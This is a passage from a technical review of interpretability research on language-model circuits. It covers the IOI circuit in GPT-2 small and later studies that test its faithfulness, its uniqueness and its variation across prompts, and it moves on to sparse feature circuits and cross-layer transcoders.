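An average can hide such cases because they are rare. If one pair in a thousand had a divergence of 6 and all the others had 0.59, the mean would rise by only 0.005. The 2022 faithfulness measure can hide even more, because sentences on which the circuit does too well cancel out those on which it does badly.

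The sentences with the largest divergences look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob enjoy themselves at a house, and Jacob then gives a necklace to someone. GPT-2 small predicts "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob" by a wide margin. In all ten of the worst IOI pairs, the circuit's first choice was the subject. Eight of the ten involved a kiss, a necklace or a ring, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when the gift is romantic. But the other two involved a basketball, and the prompts used only eight different objects, so this is at most part of the explanation.

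Their main experiment also let the place and the object differ between the two prompts, which raised the mean for IOI to 5.15 and the maximum to 14.64. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this by arguing that the 2022 account doesn't depend on the place or the object. But in eight of the ten worst pairs the circuit's first choice was "them", and Wang and colleagues never claimed to explain why the model predicts a name. The test that kept the place and the object the same is therefore stronger evidence against the 2022 account, because there the circuit chooses the wrong name.

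The Greater-Than circuit doesn't have this problem. Even in the harsher experiment, its top prediction matched the model's in all ten of the worst pairs. The largest divergences came from late years such as 1694, which leave few valid endings. So a circuit can hold up across its whole range of prompts, though the IOI circuit doesn't.

The IOI circuit also fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one on 884 of 100,000 IOI sentences. Tested in much the same way as in 2022, the circuit matched the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong, and gave the correct answer on the rest. Because the model's errors are rare, the circuit and the model still agree on almost 99% of all sentences.

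To find what was missing, Zhang and colleagues looked for heads to add at particular positions. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75% on new sentences, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. When they added random combinations instead, the share of reproduced errors reached 41% at most.

They then examined the 137 errors that only the larger circuit reproduced. They replaced the information that the added heads took from the object, such as "bone", with what those heads would have taken from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they repeated the replacement but kept the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects which name the model chooses, partly through heads in the original circuit. Wang and colleagues had suspected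 that meaning interferes with the circuit in a way like this. However, an account that includes this effect is much longer than an account of the original circuit, which had only 26 heads.

### A circuit for each prompt

All these studies looked for one circuit to cover a whole set of prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt and then compared them. Their method, ACC++, works out why each attention head attends where it does. Before the model converts attention scores into shares, the score that a head gives to a pair of positions is

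score = Σₖ σₖ · (x_d · uₖ) · (vₖ · x_s)

where x_d is the residual stream at the position that attends and x_s is the residual stream at the position it attends to. The directions uₖ and vₖ and the strengths σₖ come from the head's query and key matrices. Each k works like a channel. If the stream at one position points along uₖ and the stream at the other points along vₖ, the score rises.

The method then proceeds as follows:

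1. Start with a head that directly raises the logit of the right answer, and with a pair of positions between which it attends.
2. Split the residual stream at the attending position into the outputs of all earlier components, and split each output into its parts along the different channels.
3. Rank these parts by how much they contribute to the attention. Remove them from the top of the list until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed parts are the signals that caused the head to attend there.
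4. Do the same for the position it attends to.
5. Repeat the process for the heads that sent these signals, and continue back to the input.

The method needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompts, so the result can't depend on how someone chose to corrupt them. But it doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal, so it doesn't fill the largest gap in the 2022 account. It also explains the model's attention more directly than its answer. Franco and colleagues tested the effect on the answer separately by removing some of the signals, which often changed performance on IOI.

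They used 15 templates in both name orders, with 100 prompts for each combination, and traced the prompts that each model got right. To compare two circuits, they listed every connection in each circuit and the channel it used, then calculated the share of items the two lists had in common. They then used software to group the most similar circuits.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clearly separate groups, one for each order of the names (ABBA and BABA), and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many small groups based on wording, such as "working at the store" or "commuting to the station", and the order of the names hardly mattered. Gemma-2 2B's circuits did not divide cleanly by either name order or wording. The three models therefore differ both in their circuits and in which changes to a prompt affect them.

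The important words are in different places in ABBA and BABA prompts, so *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats the two as separate datasets. But moving the same operations to different words wouldn't have produced the two groups in GPT-2, because the comparison by Franco and colleagues ignores where in the sentence a head acts.

To find how the groups differed, they examined the most typical circuit in each. The BABA example was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an AI model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 attends to "Jack" and writes the same signal at the final "to". Because the two signals match, name mover 9.9 attends to "Kelly" and copies it.

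The ABBA example began "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house", and the right answer was "Justin". GPT-2 can't look ahead, so its processing of "Justin" can't use the fact that a second name follows, and "Justin" isn't the second item. Here head 9.9 relies on vaguer signals about parallel or repeated structure. The signals that reach its query in the two examples point in partly opposite directions, although the head has the same function in both.

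This complicates the 2022 argument that the key at IO is unlikely to be what draws the name movers' attention. The key can't reflect a later repetition, but on BABA sentences it can indicate that a name is the second of a pair. The finding also fits the earlier evidence from sparse autoencoders that the S-inhibition heads partly steer attention towards the right name on BABA sentences.

The descriptions are less reliable than the grouping. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote them from one sentence per group, and Franco and colleagues call such descriptions suggestive but not conclusive.

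They also estimated how many signals have a describable meaning. For each of about 51,000 signals from the three models, one AI model wrote a short description based on the 40 passages in which the signal was strongest. A second AI model then checked the description against 20 of those passages and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the second model accepted the description significantly more often for the strong passages than for the random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

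The standard is fairly low, as a vague description can pass it by fitting the strong passages a little better than random text. It is therefore discouraging that more than two thirds of the signals behind Gemma's answers to this simple task failed. Gemma is the largest of the three models, but they also differ in design and training data, so the comparison can't show that size is the reason. A better AI model might also have found descriptions that this one missed.

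### The same sentence in four languages

Translating the prompts changes nearly every word but leaves the task the same. Franco and colleagues wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with names suited to each language. They traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model, and in Gemma-2 2B.

Both models used mostly the same heads and MLP layers in all four languages, but the signals between these components were only partly the same. In mGPT, the circuits divided first by name order and then by language. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others. In Gemma, the circuits grouped by language but not by name order. Gemma's circuits had also not divided cleanly by name order in English.

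The more closely related two languages were, the more similar their circuits tended to be. In mGPT, the distance between circuits correlated with how much the languages differ in syntax (0.83) and how distantly they are related (0.88). The figures for Gemma were 0.80 and 0.84. But four languages make only six pairs, and all four are European, so the pattern might not hold more widely. The finding that languages share heads is firmer, because earlier research had also found this for IOI prompts and their translations.

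### One algorithm or several

GPT-2 small might run one algorithm with variants, in which it finds the repeated name, records its position and copies the other name. Or it might run several algorithms that share heads, including one for BABA sentences that looks for the second item in a pair. Both descriptions fit the finding that the same heads reappear.

The opposite signals that reach head 9.9 don't prove that the model runs several algorithms. Makelov and colleagues had treated the position signal as a variable with two values, one for each name order. If they were right, the signal should reverse between ABBA and BABA sentences even under a single algorithm. The division of whole circuits into two groups is better evidence for several algorithms, because it depends on which connections and channels the model uses, not on the sign of the signals they carry. But head 8.6 helps to direct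 the name mover in both accounts, so the two routes are hardly independent.

The choice has practical consequences. If there is one algorithm, researchers can study it on ABBA sentences and predict what the model will do on BABA sentences. If there are several, a circuit found on a mixture of prompts may combine parts that never work together on any one of them, and the usual tests might not reveal this. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by deliberately mixing two unrelated tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was addition, and the other was remembering which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, the circuits scored as follows:

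| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture is mostly the two separate circuits added together, since 98% of its connections also appear in one or both of them. Yet it looks like an excellent explanation of both tasks. The 2022 circuit also came from a mixture, of ABBA and BABA sentences, and its good average score doesn't rule out that it too combines separate circuits, on a smaller scale.

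Rai and colleagues then looked for such differences within single tasks. For IOI, they varied the number of people, the grammar and whether people were identified by names or single letters. In GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they found a circuit for each version and tested it on the other versions. Across the three models, the circuits transferred in both directions for three of 21 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 14, and in neither direction for four. None of the pairs with two-way transfer were in GPT-2 small. One-way transfer is ambiguous because one version may need everything the other needs and something more, so the four pairs with no transfer are the clearest sign of separate mechanisms.

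Other circuits are less sensitive to the prompt. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit that matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. The circuit scored 83% on its original template and between 81% and 88% on five of six altered versions, which had changes such as extra adjectives or a longer phrase between subject and verb. It failed on the sixth, which had an adverb just before the verb.

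Counting algorithms also requires a standard for how much two circuits must differ to be separate algorithms, because even two samples of the same prompts rarely give identical circuits. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, found that circuits from two halves of the same data shared only about 65 to 80% of their connections. Rewording the instructions changed the circuits about as much, while renaming the labels in the prompt lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. Nainani and colleagues' 85 to 92% overlap looks high by comparison, although the models and methods were different.

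The number of algorithms can depend on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compared how Gemma-2-2B handles 64 kinds of addition, which differed in the number of digits in each number. Sun counted two kinds as using the same circuit if the correlation between the importance of their connections was above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 gave a single family of circuits, and 0.6 gave about five. As the threshold approached 1, every kind of addition had its own circuit.

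Sun also compared the families with the model's accuracy. Sums fell into different families depending on whether the longer number came first or second, and accuracy on the two kinds of sum could differ by more than 20%, although the order doesn't change the answer. Whether the two sides are called variants or separate algorithms, the split between circuits is worth explaining because it predicts where the model will fail.

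## Whether the tests single out one explanation, from 2024

Researchers often call a circuit "causally verified", meaning that when they intervened on the model, it behaved as the circuit predicts. This is better evidence than a correlation, but how much better depends on whether the result holds under small changes to the test and whether rival explanations would also pass it. Since 2024, several studies have examined both questions, usually with the IOI circuit as their main example.

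### How the score depends on the test

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) used the same circuit but changed details of the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut individual connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
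| Replace activity with that from one three-name sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions where each head is supposed to act | Lower |
| Average over a larger set of three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use BABA sentences instead of ABBA | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections between heads at particular positions, so the test that best matches their claim cuts every connection except those between those heads at those positions. The median score on that test was well over 100%, which means the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did.

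The last row of the table concerns only arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 3/3.5, or 86%. Averaging the percentages for each sentence, 67% and 200%, gives 133%. The second method also shows how much the circuit's performance varies between sentences. The middle half of the sentences covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model gives the two names nearly equal logits, making the divisor close to zero.

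Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct test of a circuit. They show this with Tracr models, tiny transformers whose weights researchers compile from a written program, so the true algorithm is known. One such program computes, at each position, what share of the characters so far are "x". Its attention head uses the position of each character, which it gets through a connection from the input. Setting that connection to zero removes this information and breaks the program, but replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under the first test but not under the second.

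When Conmy and colleagues compared search algorithms, they counted this connection as part of the true circuit and scored the algorithms lower for omitting it. But the algorithms replaced activity with activity from other inputs, and by that standard omitting the connection was correct. Miller and colleagues scored the algorithms against the version of the circuit that matched this method, and had all of them cut individual connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

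The same choice arises for IOI. With zero ablation, the circuit would include the components that lead the model to predict a name next, while averaging activations over three-name sentences leaves them out. A faithfulness score therefore depends on both the circuit and the researchers' decision about what the task includes. Scores can still rank two circuits tested in the same way, but comparing them between studies is risky. Miller and colleagues listed the methods of seven well-known studies and found that no two were the same.

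### Formal tests and causal scrubbing

A score of 87% also leaves open what would count as a pass. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three informal ideas about circuits into statistical tests:

1. **Equivalence.** On a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. In symbols, |P(circuit scores higher) − ½| < ε, where ε is a small tolerance.
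2. **Independence.** After the circuit's removal, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
3. **Minimality.** Removing any one of the circuit's connections should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate how much an irrelevant connection matters, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models.

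| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| IOI | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-Than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The Tracr results show that a circuit can pass the tests. The failures are less damaging than they look, because the tests are strict and the equivalence test uses an odd criterion. It measures how often the circuit outscores the model, but not by how much. A circuit that always scores slightly lower than the model would therefore fail, while one that scores far too high on half the examples and far too low on the other half would pass.

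The IOI circuit may have failed on minimality because Shi and colleagues used a different test from the one of the same name that all 26 heads passed in 2022. The 2022 test required only that a head matter once some set of other heads had been removed. Shi and colleagues removed single connections from an otherwise intact circuit, where a connection to a backup head would probably look superfluous. The failure on independence is harder to dismiss. It means that information relevant to the task remains outside the circuit, as the 2022 search for gaps in completeness had already suggested.

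Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, a much easier standard to meet. They concluded that the published circuits are far from random but could be improved. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model.

All these tests check whether the circuit contains the right parts. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests claims about what each part does. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the researcher replaces a part's activity with its activity on any other input that is equivalent under the explanation. If a part is supposed to detect whether a number is even, replacing its activity on 4 with its activity on 18 shouldn't change the output. For IOI, suppose the S-inhibition heads pass on only the name and position of the subject.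 Their outputs from any other sentence with the same subject in the same position should then work equally well, even if the other name, the location or the object is different.

This is a much stricter standard than faithfulness, because a wrong label can make the explanation fail even if every listed component belongs in the circuit. Variengien's later check of the IOI circuit applied part of this standard, and between 22% and 50% of the logit difference remained. The full method treats every route from input to output separately. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left such tests out as often impractical.

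Even causal scrubbing can't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. The test is stricter for more specific explanations. The claim that every part of the model responds to the entire input would pass despite being uninformative, because the test could replace each part's activations only with those from an identical input.

### Many explanations for one small network

In very small networks, researchers can list every possible explanation and count how many pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, does this for networks trained on logical functions of a few inputs. It tries starting from a circuit and starting from an algorithm.

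Neither strategy led to a single answer. According to the summary of the results in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), one network could contain several circuits that made no errors, one circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network's internal activity. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network. These networks had no attention heads and did only one task, so the counts don't carry over to GPT-2 small. But the search covered every possibility, so the lack of a single answer can't be blamed on an incomplete search.

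Starting from an algorithm has a further weakness, because the result depends on how the algorithm's variables are mapped to the network's activity. When Wu and colleagues studied how Alpaca compares prices, they allowed this map only a change of axes. Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that an unrestricted map can fit almost any algorithm to a network. A sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm itself, so a perfect match is weak evidence that the network runs the algorithm. Wu and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to this problem because their map was simple and still worked on changed prompts, unlike a map fitted to a network with random weights. Causal evidence of this kind therefore depends partly on an assumption about how simply a network stores its variables.

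### Two IOI circuits with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival explanations in GPT-2 small itself. Instead of checking the 2022 circuit, they searched for new circuits that do the same task with as few shared connections as possible. They required each circuit to work alone, with every other connection in the model set to zero. The method is a form of learned mask:

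1. Give each connection e a number l_e, which sets the probability σ(l_e) that the search keeps the connection.
2. Adjust these numbers, with the model's weights fixed, so that the kept connections give the right answers, the rest of the model can't do the task, and the circuit stays small.
3. Save the result as a set R, then search again with an added penalty for reusing connections in R.

The penalty is

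overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e), summed over the connections e in R

where |E| is the number of connections in the model. A second search can therefore still use a connection from the first circuit, but only at a cost.

Chen and colleagues found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the model's total. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections that appear in either. The researchers describe this overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46.

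The circuits differ more in their connections than in their components. Each uses roughly 70% of the model's components, and 64% of the components used by either circuit are used by both. The penalty lowers the overlap considerably. Without it, two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. Chen and colleagues warn that the greater agreement between ordinary searches can look like evidence of a single mechanism.

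The researchers then ran 20 searches. With random starting points alone, all the circuits shared 20 connections, and with the penalty they shared 11. Average accuracy was above 99% in both cases. Chen and colleagues call this common part negligible because the circuits together used about 7,000 connections. But 20 random sets the size of these circuits would almost certainly have no connection in common, and the 11 shared connections, run alone, still gave over 90% accuracy. The result is strong evidence against a unique list of connections but weaker evidence against a common core.

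The two circuits also seem unlikely to be separate mechanisms that run side by side. Chen and colleagues believe that both are active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads, which mostly take over after damage. But when they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model scored 46%, about the same as guessing, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should have kept working. Either both circuits depend on the 96 missing connections, and so do share a common core, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

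Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. The number of ways to choose 1,000 connections from about 32,000 has more than 1,900 digits. If each connection adds a small amount to the output, and outputs within a small distance δ count as equal, there may be fewer distinguishable totals than choices. Two different choices must then give nearly the same total, just as two of 400 people must share a birthday. With enough choices, some matching pairs will also have few connections in common.

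The argument works only if the effects of connections add up almost exactly, which is questionable when the experimenter has zeroed more than 96% of the model. The counting also shows only that two circuits match each other, and it is an extra assumption that they match the full model. The number of distinguishable totals grows exponentially with the number of examples and outputs on which the circuits have to agree, so a more demanding test allows fewer coincidental matches.

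### Three connections through head 10.7

Chen and colleagues started from the 11 shared connections and searched for the smallest circuit that still does the task. They ended with a chain of three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 10.7 (the information the head copies), and from head 10.7 to the output. With everything else set to zero, the model chose the right name on 86.7% of sentences.

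Head 10.7 is a surprising choice, because it is a negative name mover and normally lowers the logit of "Mary". A plausible explanation, though an inference that the experiments don't test, is that the three connections count names. The search cut off everything that feeds the head's queries and keys, so the head has no basis for preferring one position to another and should attend equally to all of them. It then lowers the logit of every word in the sentence a little. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "John" gets the penalty twice. If p is the amount by which the head would lower a name's logit when it attends to nothing else, and n is the number of tokens, then roughly

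logit(IO) − logit(S) ≈ (2 · p_S − p_IO) / n

With p = 30 for both names and n = 15, the right name wins by 2. The wrong name wins only if the penalty for IO is more than twice the penalty for S, which might explain some of the circuit's errors. The head's weights fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues followed almost the same route when they calculated its copy score, and they found that the head nearly always lowered the logit of the name it was given.

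If this explanation is right, the three connections solve the task differently from the intact model. No part of this circuit detects a repetition or marks a position, and the head that supplies the right answer normally reduces the model's preference for that answer. A circuit that penalises the more frequent name should also choose "John" when "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice, but Nainani and colleagues found that the full model still prefers "Mary" on such sentences. Running the three connections on the same sentences would be a simple check of the inference.

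Chen and colleagues tested whether any part of a circuit is indispensable by removing the three connections from the otherwise intact model, one or more at a time.

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input → first MLP layer | 99.9% |
| First MLP layer → values of head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

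They conclude that no single connection is essential. If the three connections were in series, cutting any one would break the circuit, and cutting a second should add little. Instead, the first cut has almost no effect, and the second makes the model choose the wrong name more than two times in three. That pattern is hard to reconcile with a series, but one would expect it from parallel routes that can replace each other.

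The components have other connections, so cutting two of these could do damage beyond the chain. But once head 10.7 has lost its direct route to the output, its values can affect the answer only through the few components after it, and it's unclear why they would matter so much. Every pair also gives nearly the same result, which is odd. The table's results need to be replicated before they can support a conclusion about which connections the model can do without.

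In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues banned all three connections from the search. They could not find a circuit that did well on IOI as a whole, but they found one for ABBA sentences and another for BABA sentences, which they took as further evidence that the three connections are dispensable. But the right answer is always the first name in ABBA sentences and the second in BABA sentences, so a circuit could succeed on either set by copying the name in a fixed place, without detecting that any name is repeated. The experiment may therefore have replaced IOI with two easier tasks.

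### What the model does and what its parts can do

Zero ablation and learned masks are both likely to find computations that a model could perform but doesn't. Setting most of the connections to zero puts the rest into a state that no sentence would produce. Training a mask with more than 30,000 adjustable numbers can then find a combination that happens to give the right answer in that state. Makelov and colleagues had a similar problem with directions, when their search found an apparent position signal in an MLP layer with random weights.

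If a circuit works alone, its connections are sufficient under those conditions, but the full model may not rely on them. One control would be to run the same search on a model with shuffled weights. Another would be to search for a circuit that reliably outputs the wrong name. If such circuits were equally easy to find, finding many that output the right name would reveal little about the model.

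The finding doesn't depend entirely on zero ablation. Chen and colleagues also ran ACDC using activity from other prompts as the replacement, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 connections, of which 174 appeared in every run. About half of a typical circuit found this way is therefore stable, while the rest depends on the order of heads within a layer, which is arbitrary.

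The goal of the search makes an even larger difference. Edge Pruning normally looks for a circuit whose predictions match the full model's across the whole vocabulary. With that goal, the two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 34%. When Chen and colleagues required only the right answer to the task, the figure fell to 6.4%. They regard the first result as misleading, because matching the whole vocabulary forces the circuit to keep connections unrelated to choosing a name. But the drop in overlap can also be taken as a reason to prefer stricter goals. Ranking "Mary" above "John" is a single yes-or-no requirement for each sentence, so far more circuits can meet it than can reproduce everything the model predicts.

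### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Circuits can also differ in structure when there is good reason to think the mechanism is the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a simple copying task. Five random words precede a target word, ten other words follow, and then the first five appear again, so the model should predict the target. The words in a sequence came from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common in the training data, or from a mixture. The copying rule is the same in all five conditions. For each condition in each model, the researchers ran ACDC on three fresh sets of sequences, which gave 75 circuits.

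Any two circuits in the same model shared between 37% and 79% of their combined connections. Circuits for rare words tended to be larger in all but the smallest model. Of all the connections the searches found in the largest model, only about 15% appeared in every condition. Taken alone, these figures might suggest that the model has separate machinery for rare and common words.

As a control, the search was run three times on words from the same band. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs. Circuits from the same band overlapped by just 1 to 3 percentage points more than circuits from different bands, so most of the variation came from the search itself. Yet a circuit worked as well on the data from another run as on the data used to find it.

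They then tested what the connections that differed between conditions do. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy. Adding the connections found only for one band raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. So the extra connections help with copying in general and are barely specific to their own band. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover 99% of a circuit's accuracy.

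In a separate experiment that did not involve circuits, researchers copied a model's internal state at the final word of one sequence into another sequence with words from a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both sequences used words from the same band.

The circuits are still not quite interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common ones, but circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of what is in the smaller ones. The answer also emerged in later layers when the words were rare, so word frequency affects the computation, even if the same mechanism carries it out.

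The results also depend on testing individual connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Under that looser rule, the accuracy of the common connections rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, because information could travel along routes that the search had rejected. A circuit missing most of its parts can therefore look nearly complete.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why searches might return different circuits: the search may be unstable, several small circuits may reproduce the same behaviour equally well, or the model may contain several independent mechanisms. Their experiments support the first two. They say that only removing several circuits in a targeted way could establish the third, which Chen and colleagues claim is true of IOI.

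### Different mechanisms or different descriptions

The copying circuits are a reason for caution about the IOI circuits that differ between prompts, but the two cases aren't equivalent. Franco and colleagues found that the IOI circuits of GPT-2 small fell into two clearly separate groups, one for each name order, whereas word frequency barely affected the overlap between copying circuits. Name order, unlike word frequency, also changes which name the model has to copy. But Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one group works on the other group's sentences.

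A claim that two mechanisms differ needs at least such a transfer test, which should cover both directions and individual connections. The two circuits should also differ more than circuits found by repeated searches on the same prompts. On the transfer test, the best evidence for separate IOI mechanisms is still that Rai and colleagues found no transfer between four pairs of IOI versions.

A further test is to remove the connections specific to ABBA circuits, and separately those specific to BABA circuits. If the two sentence types depend on different mechanisms, each removal should harm performance far more on the matching type than on the other. Self-repair could hide part of the effect, so a negative result would be less informative than a positive one.

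The most direct way to choose between two explanations is to find sentences for which they predict different answers and see which answer the intact model gives. Nothing is ablated, so the result can't be an artefact of ablation. For example, sentences with three Marys are evidence that the model doesn't count names, although counting works on most ordinary IOI sentences. If two explanations predict the same results for every sentence and every intervention, there may be no fact about the model that distinguishes them, and researchers can use whichever is easier.

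Researchers also need to show that these tests can detect a real difference in mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the lack of such a demonstration the most important limitation of their study. They tried a task in which the model had to copy a word from before the repeated passage instead of after it, hoping that this would require a different mechanism, but the model got every example wrong. Small networks trained on modular addition could provide the demonstration. Some of them use the Clock algorithm and others the Pizza algorithm, and a test that can't tell those apart is unlikely to distinguish between mechanisms for IOI.

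## Circuits of features and neurons in large models, from 2024

Most of the circuits discussed so far consist of attention heads, whole MLP layers and the connections between them. Even if tests could single out one such circuit, its parts might still be hard to describe, because one head can do several jobs and an MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. In 2024, researchers began building circuits from smaller units, hoping that each would have a single meaning.

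Individual neurons are the obvious unit smaller than heads, but many looked no easier to describe. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the usual explanation was superposition. On this view, a network with more concepts to represent than neurons gives each concept a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons, and lets the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons could also be polysemantic because the network stores concepts along perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons.

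### Features instead of heads

If the meaningful units are directions, researchers have to find them first. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which Makelov and colleagues had tried on the IOI circuit. It splits a vector x of activations, such as the output of an MLP layer at one token, into

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + ε

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its strength on this input, b is a constant and ε is the error, the part of x that the features miss. Training adjusts the features over many examples so that the error is small and most strengths are zero. Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active. Anthropic (2023) first applied the method to a one-layer model, and in 2024 Anthropic scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model at the time.

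To study how a model uses its features, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied to features the kind of search and tests that researchers had used for IOI. They trained autoencoders for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M. They then treated each feature at each token position as a component they could ablate, estimated its effect with integrated gradients, and kept the features and connections with the largest effects. The task was to match a verb to its subject, for example by preferring "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like".

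Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Human raters also found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. But comparing the sizes isn't quite fair, because a single error term contains everything the features don't capture at that point in the model, which was between 1 and 15% of the variation in the activations. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

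Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 features and error terms were left, few enough to label by hand. The resulting circuit describes a plausible algorithm in which some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the clause between subject and verb begins or ends, which lets the model carry the subject's number past "managers". But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so it failed to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on the task.

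The labels were still accurate enough to be useful. Marks and colleagues took a profession classifier trained on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, and removed the features that a person judged to be about gender. Across the four groups of male and female professors and nurses, the lowest accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%.

### Building a replacement model

Autoencoder features describe the activations at one point in the model, but not how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder is trained to predict the layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features. Researchers can then trace how one feature influences another without analysing the neurons in between.

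In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that used this idea on much larger models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method, which relies on a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of every MLP layer from there on:

aˡ = g(W_enc xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ W_dec(k→l) aᵏ, for k from 1 to l

Here aˡ holds the strengths of the features that read at layer l, g sets weak values to zero, and ŷˡ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer l.

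Cross-layer transcoders shorten the explanation. On an analogy about Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer, but also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened one another. If the real model contains that loop, the shorter explanation is wrong about how the model works.

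Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy prompts by using only those that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

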